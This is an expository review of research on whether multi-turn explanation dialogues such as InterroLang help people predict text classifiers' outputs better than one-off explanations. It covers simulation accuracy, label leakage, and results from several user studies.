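# Do explanation dialogues help people predict an NLP model's output better than one-off explanations?

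## What it means to predict a model's output from an explanation

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with text. Much of its work involves classifiers, programs that assign a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and nobody can tell from the millions of numbers inside one why it gave a text a particular label. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which produce an account of an output that a person can follow. Usually the person gets a one-off explanation, a single account with no chance to ask for more. In an explanation dialogue, the person asks questions over several turns and receives explanations in reply. To test whether either kind helps people understand the model better, researchers often hide the model's output and ask people to guess it.

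*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds an explanation dialogue around a classifier that labels social-media posts offensive or not offensive. One sample tweet in the paper calls a woman in the news a liar, insults her looks and alleges that she sold herself for cash. To predict the classifier's output, a user reads the tweet and an explanation, but not the label, and works out which label the classifier gave. The classifier is the explained model, the one whose outputs the user is trying to understand. Separate software produces the explanations, and it can misdescribe the classifier. Faithfulness is the usual word for how accurately an explanation reflects what the explained model does.

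### Five ways to explain one label

Most of the samples here follow those in *InterroLang*.

- A feature attribution scores how much each word contributed to the output. For this tweet the highest scores go to "fat", "ugly" and "liar".
- A free-text rationale justifies the output in ordinary sentences, for instance by pointing out that the text contains several insults about the woman's body.
- A counterfactual example is an edited input that changes the output. Swap the three insults for neutral words, and the label becomes not offensive.
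- An adversarial example is an input that makes the model go wrong, typically after a small edit. If the misspelling "ug1y" got the tweet past the classifier, the misspelt tweet would be one.
- Similar training examples are texts from the data on which the model learned that resemble the one in question, here another tweet about a woman with an "ugly personality".

Counterfactual and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because both edit the text and both can flip the model's label. They differ in the label the edited text should have. *Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) uses a film review that praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a model labels positive. Changing "best" to "worst" and "unpredictable" to "predictable" makes the review negative, so the result is a counterfactual example. Changing "best" to "finest" keeps the review positive, so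 if the label still flips to negative, the model has made a mistake and the example is adversarial. The adversarial sample printed in *InterroLang* does not clearly fit this distinction. It is a polite sentence questioning the timing of the woman's statement, and it would be adversarial only if the classifier still labelled it offensive.

### Scoring the guess

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed the guessing task as a test of explanations. People receive an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The score is simulation accuracy, the share of guesses that match:

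$$\text{simulation accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of guesses, $g_i$ is the person's guess on case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's actual output, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a person who matches the classifier on 17 of 20 tweets scores 85%, even if the classifier mislabelled six of those 17.

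In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an unchanged input. In counterfactual simulation, the person has already seen an input with its output or its explanation, and predicts what the model will do with a changed version. For example, a person who knows that the classifier labelled the tweet offensive might predict its label for the same tweet without the word "ugly". Doshi-Velez and Kim originally wanted people to name the change that would produce a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead supplied the edited text and asked people to predict the result, which is easier to run on a large scale. Newer work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same form. Counterfactual simulation is a test, whereas a counterfactual example is a type of explanation, and a study can use either without the other.

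### Right answers, good ratings and trust

Suppose the classifier misses the insults and labels the tweet not offensive. A user who guesses "offensive" has mispredicted the model, even though the tweet is offensive. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem when researchers grade explanations by how closely they resemble human ones. If the correct label is A and the model outputs B, an explanation that argues for A gets the better grade, although it suggests a different output from the one the model gave.

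Models are right most of the time, so a user who knows the right answers can often predict a model's output without any explanation. One of the models explained in *InterroLang* answers yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and gets 72.11% of them right. A user who knew nothing about this model but answered every question correctly would match its output on about 72 out of 100 questions, a simulation accuracy of 72%. The same sort of user would reach 81% on the offensive-tweet classifier, which is right 81.42% of the time. A reported simulation accuracy of 85% would therefore be only about 13 points above what this user would reach on the first model, and about 4 points above on the second.

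Real people make mistakes too. If a user answers a share $h$ of two-option questions correctly, the model answers a share $a$ correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{expected match} = ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $a = 0.72$ this comes to 0.648 + 0.028, or about 68%.

A researcher can remove this advantage by choosing test items so that the model is wrong on half of them. The all-knowing user then matches the model 50% of the time, which is chance, and setting $a = 0.5$ in the formula gives 50% for every value of $h$. But the formula assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and some questions are hard for both. A user who gets 95% of the questions right where the model is right, but only 70% where it is wrong, would match the model on 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5% of the balanced set without knowing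 anything about the model. So even with a balanced test, researchers need to measure how well the same people, or similar people, guess the model's output without an explanation.

Users can also score well without understanding the model if it predicts one label more often than the others. If a classifier labelled 70 tweets in 100 not offensive, a user who always guessed "not offensive" would score 70%. Hase and Bansal kept both strategies from working by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each label.

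An explanation that users like may not help them predict the model's output, because it can be fluent and sensible yet describe reasoning that the classifier never carried out. When Hase and Bansal asked users to rate explanations and then predict the model's output, they found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, although they had too little data to rule out a link. Helpfulness ratings are worth collecting, since people will not use a tool they dislike, but they cannot replace a measure of prediction accuracy.

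Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, distinguish the trust people report from well-placed trust, which is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Their participants judged whether a question-answering model would be correct on each of 100 questions, of which it had answered 50 correctly. Someone who always or never trusted the model would have scored 50%, so an explanation that only made people more confident in it would not have improved their scores.

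Predicting whether a model will be right is close to simulation, which means predicting its output, but the two are not always the same. If there are only two labels, a person who knows the correct one and can tell whether the model will be right also knows its output. But an open question has many possible wrong answers, so a person may predict that the model will be wrong without knowing what it will answer.

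### When the explanation gives the answer away

In the tweet example, where the label is hidden, the user might receive the rationale "the text contains several insults about the woman's body". The user could then guess "offensive" without reading the tweet. This is called label leakage, where the explanation gives away the output that the user is supposed to predict. A correct guess then shows that the user understood the rationale, but not whether they learned anything about how the classifier works.

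Other kinds of explanation can also reveal the model's output. LIME, a popular attribution method, fits a simple model around one input to estimate the weight of each word, and its display can include the predicted probability of each label. As Hase and Bansal note, that makes forward simulation trivial. A counterfactual example reveals the output when there are only two labels, because a user who reads that an edit would make the tweet not offensive knows that the model labeled the original offensive. An attribution may reveal the label in its wording, if it lists the most important words "for the hate speech label", and even a bare list of "fat", "ugly" and "liar" is a strong hint.

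Hase and colleagues measured how common leakage is by training a language model to guess outputs and seeing how often it succeeded from the explanation alone. In one example, the question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so the output can be inferred without the question. Human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time for commonsense questions like this one, and about 97% of the time for a task on how two sentences relate.

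They rightly do not conclude that an explanation is bad because it leaks the label. A good reason for a conclusion normally makes the conclusion obvious, and a user who wants to know why the tweet got its label doesn't benefit from an explanation that obscures it. But if the aim is to learn whether people can predict the model's output on the next tweet, for which they will have no explanation, their scores on tweets whose explanations named the label are little evidence. Experimenters have found ways to control for both leakage and what people can guess unaided, and the results are rather different when they do.

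### Why researchers expected a dialogue to help

In *Mediators*, a position paper with no user study, Feldhus and colleagues argued for explanation dialogues in NLP before anyone had tested them on text models. They reason that human attention is limited, so a complete account of why a classifier produced a label would overwhelm the reader, and that people explaining things to each other pick out a few relevant causes. They want a system to do the same by giving a small "atomic" explanation at each turn and letting the user ask for more until satisfied.

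A one-off explanation cannot answer follow-up questions. A user who sees that "ugly" scored high might ask what the model would predict without it, which word matters most in the second half of the tweet, or which words count towards the opposite label. Each question is about something this particular user is unsure of, which no designer could have known in advance.

*Mediators* also argues for mixing explanation types because their weaknesses differ. Rationales convince people easily, but the programs that write them usually learn from human justifications, so a rationale may sound right without being faithful to the model. Other methods can track the model more closely but are harder to read. *Mediators* suggests that attributions and rationales help people form a hypothesis about the model, and that counterfactual and adversarial examples let them check it. With our tweet, the rationale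 about body-shaming might lead a user to suppose that the classifier ignores the word "liar". If the classifier still labels the tweet offensive after neutral words replace "fat" and "ugly", that guess becomes doubtful, and the user will predict the label of the next tweet differently. This is the most direct way for conversation to improve simulation accuracy, but it depends on users asking the question that would prove them wrong, and we can't safely assume they will.

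In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) found evidence that people wanted such systems. They held half-hour interviews with 26 practitioners who already used explanation methods at work. Of these, 14 were doctors who also do research and worked with models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who worked with models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. The interviewees liked gaining some understanding of their models. But 25 disliked that explanations were not conversational, 24 disliked being unable to follow up, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. In addition, 24 complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was, a problem of faithfulness that adding a chat interface does not solve.

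The paper gives both 24 and 25 as the number of interviewees who wanted dialogue. Most likely, 24 raised the idea themselves and one of the remaining two agreed when the interviewers asked. Either way, nearly all of the 26 wanted dialogue, but they were imagining it, with diagnosis and loan models in mind rather than text classifiers, and nobody had to predict an output. Seventeen wanted the system to decide which explanation to run, so many of them wanted a system that answers well more than a list of explanations to choose from.

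Researchers still hope that dialogue will make explanations more effective. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that the conversation around an explanation is part of what makes it work. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) predicts that open conversation will produce better understanding and more accurate predictions than a fixed set of questions and answers, but warns that fluent language models may give people an illusion of understanding. But Feldhus (2024), looking back on several systems including his own, writes that they often resemble question answering, in which the user requests an explanation and the system supplies it with little regard for the earlier conversation.

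### What else could raise the score

If people do predict a model better after a dialogue than after a one-off explanation, as Feldhus and colleagues claim in *InterroLang*, the cause may be the number of explanations they saw rather than the conversation. Someone who has asked three questions has also seen three explanations. If each explanation had an independent 60% chance of settling the label, at least one of the three would settle it in about 94% of cases (1 − 0.4³), whether the user had asked for them or found them all on a page. Some of the gain might also be leakage, because every extra turn is another chance for an explanation to include the label itself.

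A static report, which puts several explanations on one page but doesn't let readers ask questions, is a fairer comparison for the dialogue than a single explanation. If both groups see the same explanations, the amount of information can't account for a difference between them.

Better prediction after a dialogue could still come from the extra time it takes. A conversation takes longer than looking at highlighted words, and a person who spends four minutes on a tweet may predict better than one who spends thirty seconds, with or without a chatbot. Hase and Bansal let their users read at their own pace, but mention that an experimenter could hold exposure time equal instead of the number of examples.

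Effort is harder to account for. To ask a useful question, people have to notice what they don't understand and put it into words, which may teach them something before they get an answer. This effort is arguably part of how dialogue works, not a flaw in the comparison. But a page that required readers to write down their own guess before each explanation might prompt the same effort without a system that understands questions.

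## How far one-off explanations help people predict text classifiers

To compare dialogues with one-off explanations, researchers first need to know how well people predict a classifier after a one-off explanation. Figures published before 2020 were hard to trust. Hase and Bansal counted three studies that tested people on the same items they had seen explained, and found none that measured how well people predict after seeing the same examples without explanations. They designed an experiment to fix both problems and ran it on two neural classifiers, one that labels snippets of film reviews positive or negative and one that uses tabular census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

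### How the test worked

The forward simulation test had four phases.

1. Users studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the classifier's label but no explanation.
2. They predicted the classifier's label for 16 or 32 new items, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the labels of the phase 2 items a second time.

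The result is the change in simulation accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4. Users saw explanations only for the 16 examples, not for the test items, so the explanations could not leak the answers. Phase 2 was the baseline because people learn something about a classifier just by seeing how it labels 16 reviews. Users had to answer every item because, if they could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covers only a few unusual inputs could score well on those. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test items.

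The counterfactual simulation test had two rounds, one without explanations and one with an explanation of each original item. In both, users could see each original's correct label and the label the classifier gave it. A program edited the originals by swapping words for related ones, so the edited versions often read oddly. For example, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Each edit had an even chance of changing the classifier's label.

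Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. This is a little too strong, because by phase 4 the users had also read the examples twice and thought about the test items twice, and no group did the same without explanations. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), who reused the four phases in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, acknowledge that the design cannot easily separate the effect of the explanations from that of growing familiarity with the material. Unless users got tired, this flaw would make explanations look more helpful than they are.

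The users were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing implausibly fast. Ten users took a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. This gave Hase and Bansal 39 tests and 2,166 predictions across ten combinations of data and explanation.

### What the explanations added

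Each user saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words or census fields with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the classifier very likely to keep its label. Prototype showed the training example closest to the input in the model's internal representation. Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the label flipped, and showed the intermediate steps along with the final counterfactual example. Composite showed all four on one page.

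The table gives the change in accuracy for both tests combined, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. Users rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Text: change | Text: rating | Tabular: change | Tabular: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | 4.78 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | 3.86 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | 4.20 |
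| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 3.85 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | 4.47 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | 5.10 |

On film reviews, users predicted the classifier's output with 62.7% accuracy before seeing explanations, and no explanation method clearly changed that. The largest gain, 3.8 points for Composite, has an interval from about −7 to +15 points. The experiment was too small to distinguish a useless explanation from one that adds ten points, so it did not show that explanations are useless for text.

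On census records, users started at 70.7% accuracy, and LIME produced the only clear gain in the table. This is probably because every record has the same few fields, so what a user learns about age or education from one person applies to the next. By contrast, a word that mattered in one film review may never appear again.

Hase and Bansal also grouped the results by type of test, this time combining text and tabular data. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (± 8.6) but not in forward simulation (−2.6 ± 9.6). Across the two groupings, only two of 20 comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold. About one would pass by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so both findings need repeating. Prototype is itself a classifier, built to explain itself, so a developer can't simply attach it to a classifier already in use.

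One item shows how a one-off explanation can fail. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It labelled an edited version beginning "A teary film" negative, which only 7 of 13 users predicted after reading their explanations. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for the positive label, but that rule doesn't show what the classifier does when the word is absent. A dialogue would let users ask about that.

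### More explanations, and better-liked ones

The Composite condition is close to a static report, so it should have helped if seeing more explanations were enough to improve prediction. Even with more users than any other condition, it showed no clear gain on either kind of data.

On census records, LIME alone added 11.3 points, while the page with LIME and three other explanations added 0.3. This 11-point difference could easily be chance, because its margin of error is roughly 14 points either way if one treats the two groups as independent. If the difference is real, users of the combined page may have had too much to read and remember, which would fit the argument in *Mediators* that people need explanations in small pieces.

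Users nevertheless gave Composite the second-highest average rating, behind LIME, on both kinds of data when asked whether an explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On text, users' prediction accuracy rose by only one point with LIME, despite its top rating.

In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict accuracy. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Even at the top of these ranges, ratings would be a poor way to choose between explanations, because the five methods' average ratings on text differ by less than one point, which would correspond to less than about five points of accuracy.

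Schoenegger and colleagues later found that people predicted less accurately with the type of explanation that was rated most useful. Their 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, predicted whether detectors would label a text as written by a human or by a machine. Among those who saw LIME explanations, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Yet they rated their explanations as more useful than other participants rated Anchor or SHAP, an attribution method that scores every word. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.8% with SHAP and from 69.4% to 69.9% with Anchor, but neither change was clear. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may have played a part, because LIME showed only the ten most influential words. A list that short may be pleasant to read but leave out information the reader needs to predict the output.

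### Letting people edit the text

Hase and Bansal's users had only 16 examples to learn from, and some reported struggling to remember them during the prediction rounds, so the training may have been too short for the explanations to help. In *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), 30 crowdworkers each studied 40 explained film reviews, then predicted a classifier's label on 20 unexplained ones, half of which it had got wrong. Workers who had seen LIME highlights scored 68%, those who had seen highlights based on the network's attention weights scored 69%, and those who had seen random words highlighted scored 75%. The real explanations showed no advantage over the random highlights, though with about ten people per group the differences may be due to chance.

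*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) went further and let participants experiment on a classifier while learning to predict whether it would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones with only about 60% accuracy, so participants could not rely much on knowing the right answers. The study used two classifiers. One was a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up a fixed weight for each word, and it was right 87.8% of the time. The other was built on BERT, a neural language model, and was right 89.8% of the time.

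In the training phase, participants read a review and guessed the classifier's label. The screen then showed the actual label, the classifier's confidence and, for most groups, highlights on the important words. Participants then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence or change its label. The label, confidence and highlights updated as they typed. They could rephrase or cut incidental details, such as by changing "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change what the review said about the stay. One test review followed every two training reviews and worked the same way, but without highlights. Spacing out the test reviews was meant to help with the memory problem. Each participant completed 20 training and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes.

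The study had 173 participants in seven groups. Two groups, one for each classifier, received no explanations but could still edit. For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, an attribution method that uses the network's internal calculations. For the other two BERT groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT 88.2% of the time. Both groups saw highlights based on the student's word weights, and one also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

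| Classifier | Explanation in training | Simulation accuracy (95% interval) | Test reviews whose label participants flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% (50–57) | 15.0% |
| Linear | The model's own word weights | 54.5% (51–58) | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% (54–61) | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% (53–60) | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% (54–60) | 13.6% |
| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5% (57–64) | 21.3% |
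| BERT | Student's word weights and word list | 55.7% (51–60) | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved simulation accuracy. Arora and colleagues call this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, for two reasons. First, their participants had much more access to the classifier. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the output for about 225 different inputs, compared with 16 examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test. Second, the result also held for the linear model, which researchers usually regard as easy to interpret. The weights displayed for that model are the ones it actually uses, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the negative result in that case.

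The estimates are also more precise. The differences from the groups without explanations have margins of error of about 4 to 7 points, compared with 9 to 13 in Hase and Bansal's text results. These estimates rule out large gains but not small ones. The best group, which saw the student's word weights, was 3.4 points ahead, with an interval from −2.0 to +8.8.

However, the scoring may hide some learning. Participants guessed before they saw each explanation, so Arora and colleagues pooled the guesses from training and test. The totals therefore include guesses on the first few reviews, when participants had learned little, which would dilute any improvement late in the session.

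### What people learned from editing

Some explanations did help participants change the classifier's output. With the student's weights and the word list, participants flipped BERT's label on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% without explanations, even though the list was no longer on screen. About one in five edits used a word from the list. LIME did not help, and integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible.

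For the linear model, seeing the weights raised the share of labels that participants flipped in training from 8.2% to 36.7%, but this advantage disappeared in the test phase. Participants who had seen the weights still lowered the model's confidence on test reviews by 3.0 points more than those who had not. The paper describes this difference as significant at the 5% level, but the reported interval of −0.2 to +6.0 includes zero, so the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

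The people who were best at manipulating BERT were no better than the others at predicting it. Someone who knows that a handful of words push a review towards "fake" can add or delete them and watch the confidence change, but to predict the label of a new review, they would have to weigh those words against all the others in it. Many reviews will contain few of those words, or words that push in opposite directions. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that people may learn a few associations without grasping how the model combines them. Inattention does not explain the result well, because participants clearly used the highlights. In each group for which the paper reports it, the first word that people deleted was among the top fifth of highlighted words at least 42% of the time, about twice what random deletion would give.

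The editing screen let participants interact with the classifier without a conversation. Deleting a word showed them what the classifier would predict without it, and this answer was always faithful because it came from the classifier itself. Participants could also investigate whatever puzzled them, which is much of what advocates of dialogue want. Yet the BERT group that could edit but saw no explanations predicted the classifier's output correctly only 57.1% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the model but judges correctly whether a review is fake 60% of the time would match it about 58% of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. So there is no sign that some 200 self-chosen what-if questions taught people to predict the classifier.

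This does not measure what editing adds, because every group could edit. Participants were also trying to lower the classifier's confidence, which gave them no reason to try edits that would reveal where their idea of the model was wrong. They also could not ask for another kind of explanation, such as a similar training example, or for a summary of how the model generally behaves. The success of the word list suggests that such a summary may be useful. If a dialogue does better than the editing screen, it will probably be because of what users can ask for, since the editing screen already let them test their own ideas.

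### Why some studies report 90%

Some published results are much higher than 55 to 65%. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, built a text classifier that explains each label by showing similar training examples. Crowdworkers who saw these explanations matched its output on 90% of film-review snippets and on 92% of items in a task about whether a sentence answers a question. However, the questionnaire showed each explanation next to the item whose label the workers had to predict. In the printed sample, a snippet praising the best Korean film of 2002 appears with five similar reviews, all marked positive, which nearly gives away the classifier's decision.

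The results for meaningless explanations, in which the matched examples were random, support this reading. Workers scored 42% on film reviews and 49% on the other task. The classifier is right on well over 90% of film reviews, so workers who only judged the snippet's sentiment should have scored far higher than 42%. Most likely they relied on the labels on the matched examples, which were now a random mixture.

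LIME scored 87% on film reviews, but the sample questionnaire for it asks people for the sentiment of the review, not for the model's prediction. Positive words are in green and negative words in red. Because the classifier is so accurate, a correct answer about the sentiment nearly always counts as a successful simulation.

Some recent studies still show participants explanations for the test items. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did this with items on which the classifiers were 80 to 90% accurate, but participants first labelled the items without explanations, which at least provides a baseline.

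Scores are lower again when a study shows the explanation on the test item but balances correct and incorrect outputs. In the question-answering study by Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, people judged whether a model's answer was right. Accuracy was 58.2% when they saw only the question and the answer, and 63.5% when they also saw the question broken into two simpler ones, with the model's answers to both. The gain of about five points is statistically significant. For example, a question about the mother of a company's founder would be split into "Who founded the company?" and "Who is that person's mother?" This resembles a short dialogue in which somebody else has chosen the follow-up questions.

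The gain depended on the model's replies, since accuracy was 56.6% when people saw the simpler questions without the replies. It also depended on good questions, as the 63.5% came from a set filtered for high quality. When three existing programs wrote the questions instead, accuracy was between 53.1% and 58.3%, no better than with no follow-up.

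## InterroLang: how the dialogue works and how users rated its answers

InterroLang lets users ask for different kinds of explanation by typing questions in English, unlike the editing screen for hotel reviews. Feldhus and colleagues adapted it from TalkToModel, a chat system for models of tabular data, and connected it to three text classifiers. Two are the classifiers for yes/no questions (from the BoolQ dataset, 72.11% accuracy) and for offensive tweets (from OLID, 81.42% accuracy). The third identifies whether a speaker in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, is giving information, asking a question, making a request or suggestion, or accepting or refusing one. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, is 68.7%.

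For BoolQ, Feldhus and colleagues chose a compact version of BERT, partly because smaller models make more mistakes, which gives users more to ask about.

### From a typed question to a reply

The paper includes a sample conversation about BoolQ item 42. The item pairs the question "is there an interstate that goes coast to coast" with a paragraph about U.S. Route 20, a highway that crosses the country. After looking at the item, the user types "Please show me the token attributions for this id." Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the classifier splits a text into. The system handles the request in four steps.

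1. It recognises the intent, meaning the kind of request. A small neural model picks one of 23 intents, most of which correspond to an operation that the system can carry out. Here the operation is token attribution.
2. It fills the slots, which are details such as an item number, a label or the number of results wanted. The user typed "this id" instead of a number, so the system uses 42, the last item discussed.
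3. It combines the two into a command, roughly "filter id 42 and nlpattribute", and runs it. To save time, the system can look up attributions that it calculated earlier.
4. It inserts the result into a prewritten template and shows the reply.

The reply lists the top five tokens as "disco", "##nu", "that", "##nti" and a hyphen. Three of these are fragments of "discontinuity", the paragraph's word for a gap in Route 20 at Yellowstone National Park.

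The user then asks, "Can you do an adversarial attack?" The question doesn't refer to any item, but the system again applies it to item 42. It replaces "goes" with "die", presumably because "go" can mean "die", and reports that the classifier's answer changes from true to false.

When several intents receive high scores, the system asks which one the user meant. If an essential slot is empty, it asks the user to fill it, for example with "Could you please specify for which instance I should provide a counterfactual?" It uses a default for empty optional slots.

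Users can therefore ask follow-up questions, but only in a limited sense. The system stores which operations it ran and on which items, but not what the user has understood, so it would give the same list of tokens to someone who had just complained that word fragments make no sense. Users must also choose their next question without suggestions from the system. Feldhus and colleagues left such suggestions to future work, and Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) added them in *LLMCheckup*, a successor from the same group. For instance, if a user asks for attributions, the newer system may suggest a rationale next. Wang, Anikina and colleagues did not test it on users.

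### Where the explanations come from

InterroLang explains a classifier with a different tool for each operation, and these tools differ in how much they depend on the classifier.

| Explanation | Tool | How it uses the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Integrated Gradients | Calculates scores from its internal workings |
| Counterfactual example | Polyjuice, a text generator built on GPT-2 | Rewrites the text, then checks the label |
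| Adversarial example | OpenAttack, a toolkit for fooling classifiers | Swaps words to make the label change |
| Similar training examples | Sentence Transformers, which compares texts by meaning | Not at all |
| Free-text rationale | Dolly, a language model that imitates sample rationales written by ChatGPT | Takes its label as given and justifies it |

InterroLang chooses similar examples by how close they are in meaning. Feldhus and colleagues had wanted something closer to influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected an output, but these take too much computation. The tweet about an "ugly personality" may therefore resemble the user's tweet but have had little effect on how the classifier labels it.

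Templates stop the system from making up results, because every number in a reply comes from a program that ran. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a collection of questions for training and testing such systems, gives this as the main reason for a fixed list of intents. It argues that a conversation should be as faithful as possible, and that a language model that answers freely cannot guarantee this. Templates protect only the step from the tool to the reply. *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) describes explanations as "as faithful as the underlying method allows", so a template can accurately report a bad attribution. Rationales lack even this protection because a language model writes the whole text.

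### How often the system understands the question

Parsing means converting a typed question into a command. Feldhus and colleagues tested it on questions that participants in their user study had asked, and counted a parse as right only if it matched the correct command exactly.

| Parser | BoolQ | OLID | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sample question | 34.02% | 30.26% | 32.51% |
| GPT-Neo | 72.54% | 67.11% | 70.44% |
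| FLAN-T5 | 74.18% | 66.67% | 75.86% |
| BERT with adapters | 79.33% | 84.25% | 83.94% |

The best parser is BERT with two adapters, small sets of extra weights that Feldhus and colleagues trained to recognise intents and slots. It beat GPT-Neo, a language model about 25 times its size that had only 20 examples in its prompt.

A parsing accuracy of about 80% still makes an error likely over several questions. If errors are independent, the chance that five questions are all parsed correctly is only 31% to 42%, depending on the task. Clarification questions may catch some of the errors, but only when the parser's confidence is low.

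Some of the questions were also easy, because the interface offers sample questions that users can send as they are or edit, and many students used them. The paper gives inconsistent counts of copied questions, ranging from 19% to 41% of the 812 asked. Adapter accuracy was highest on OLID, where users copied most, and lowest on BoolQ, where they copied least, though the other parsers don't follow this pattern. Accuracy could well be lower on questions users wrote entirely themselves.

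The damage from a wrong parse depends on whether the user notices. Someone who asks for a rationale and gets a list of tokens can see that something went wrong and rephrase the question. But if the system gets the item number wrong, it will show normal-looking attributions for a different paragraph and apply the next question about "this sample" to that paragraph too. A user who asks for a counterfactual example and receives an adversarial one may mistake a flaw in the classifier for its ordinary reasoning. In either of these last two cases, the user would misunderstand the model and have no reason to suspect it. Wang and colleagues warn in *CoXQL* that such failures also reduce users' trust in the system.

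Parsing has improved since 2023. *LLMCheckup*, which uses a single language model to parse questions, label texts and explain the labels, reached 88.24% accuracy, and the best model in *CoXQL* reached 93.81%. These figures come from different sets of questions, so they do not measure progress exactly. Requests with several slots remain difficult. None of the seven language models tested in *CoXQL* correctly parsed "Top 3 important features for id 3!", where one 3 is a quantity and the other an item number. The 2025 study found accuracy of nearly 95% in English, but the best results in German, Chinese, Russian and Telugu were between 78% and 89%.

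Some newer systems have no separate parser. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model reads the question and selects one of the available operations, while ordinary software calculates the explanation. A better parser doesn't help much if the system runs the right operation but the user doesn't understand the result. Mathur and Desai include ways to repair a conversation after a failed explanation among the open problems for designers.

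### How the students rated single replies

Ten students of computer science or computational linguistics tried the system on all three tasks. They worked as research assistants at the institute where Feldhus and colleagues built it, but had no experience with the three classifiers. They could rate each reply positively or negatively for correctness, helpfulness and their satisfaction with it, but only before asking a follow-up question.

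The table shows the share of positive votes for 12 of the 18 kinds of reply, in order of helpfulness.

| Reply | Subject | Correct | Helpful | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Dataset | 89.66% | 87.27% | 87.72% |
| Summary of mistakes | Whole model | 81.25% | 68.75% | 77.09% |
| Model's confidence | One text | 62.86% | 67.50% | 63.41% |
| Performance figures | Whole model | 72.50% | 65.79% | 76.19% |
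| Free-text rationale | One text | 62.07% | 62.50% | 65.45% |
| Feature attribution, all texts | Whole model | 50.00% | 50.00% | 31.32% |
| Similar training examples | One text | 53.57% | 45.61% | 62.50% |
| Text of an item | One text | 52.94% | 44.44% | 42.19% |
| Model card | Whole model | 56.25% | 43.75% | 45.06% |
| Feature attribution, one text | One text | 55.88% | 42.25% | 50.00% |
| Adversarial example | One text | 61.90% | 40.00% | 37.50% |
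| Counterfactual example | One text | 40.00% | 27.03% | 21.62% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that users received most operations positively. The helpfulness ratings narrowly support this, with 10 of the 18 kinds of reply getting more than half positive votes. But those 10 were mostly basic facts and statistics. Of the five ways to explain a single label described earlier, only the free-text rationale passed 50%. The paper's abstract also calls feature attribution helpful in explaining the models, but these votes do not support that. Any case for attributions would have to come from the separate test in which people predicted labels.

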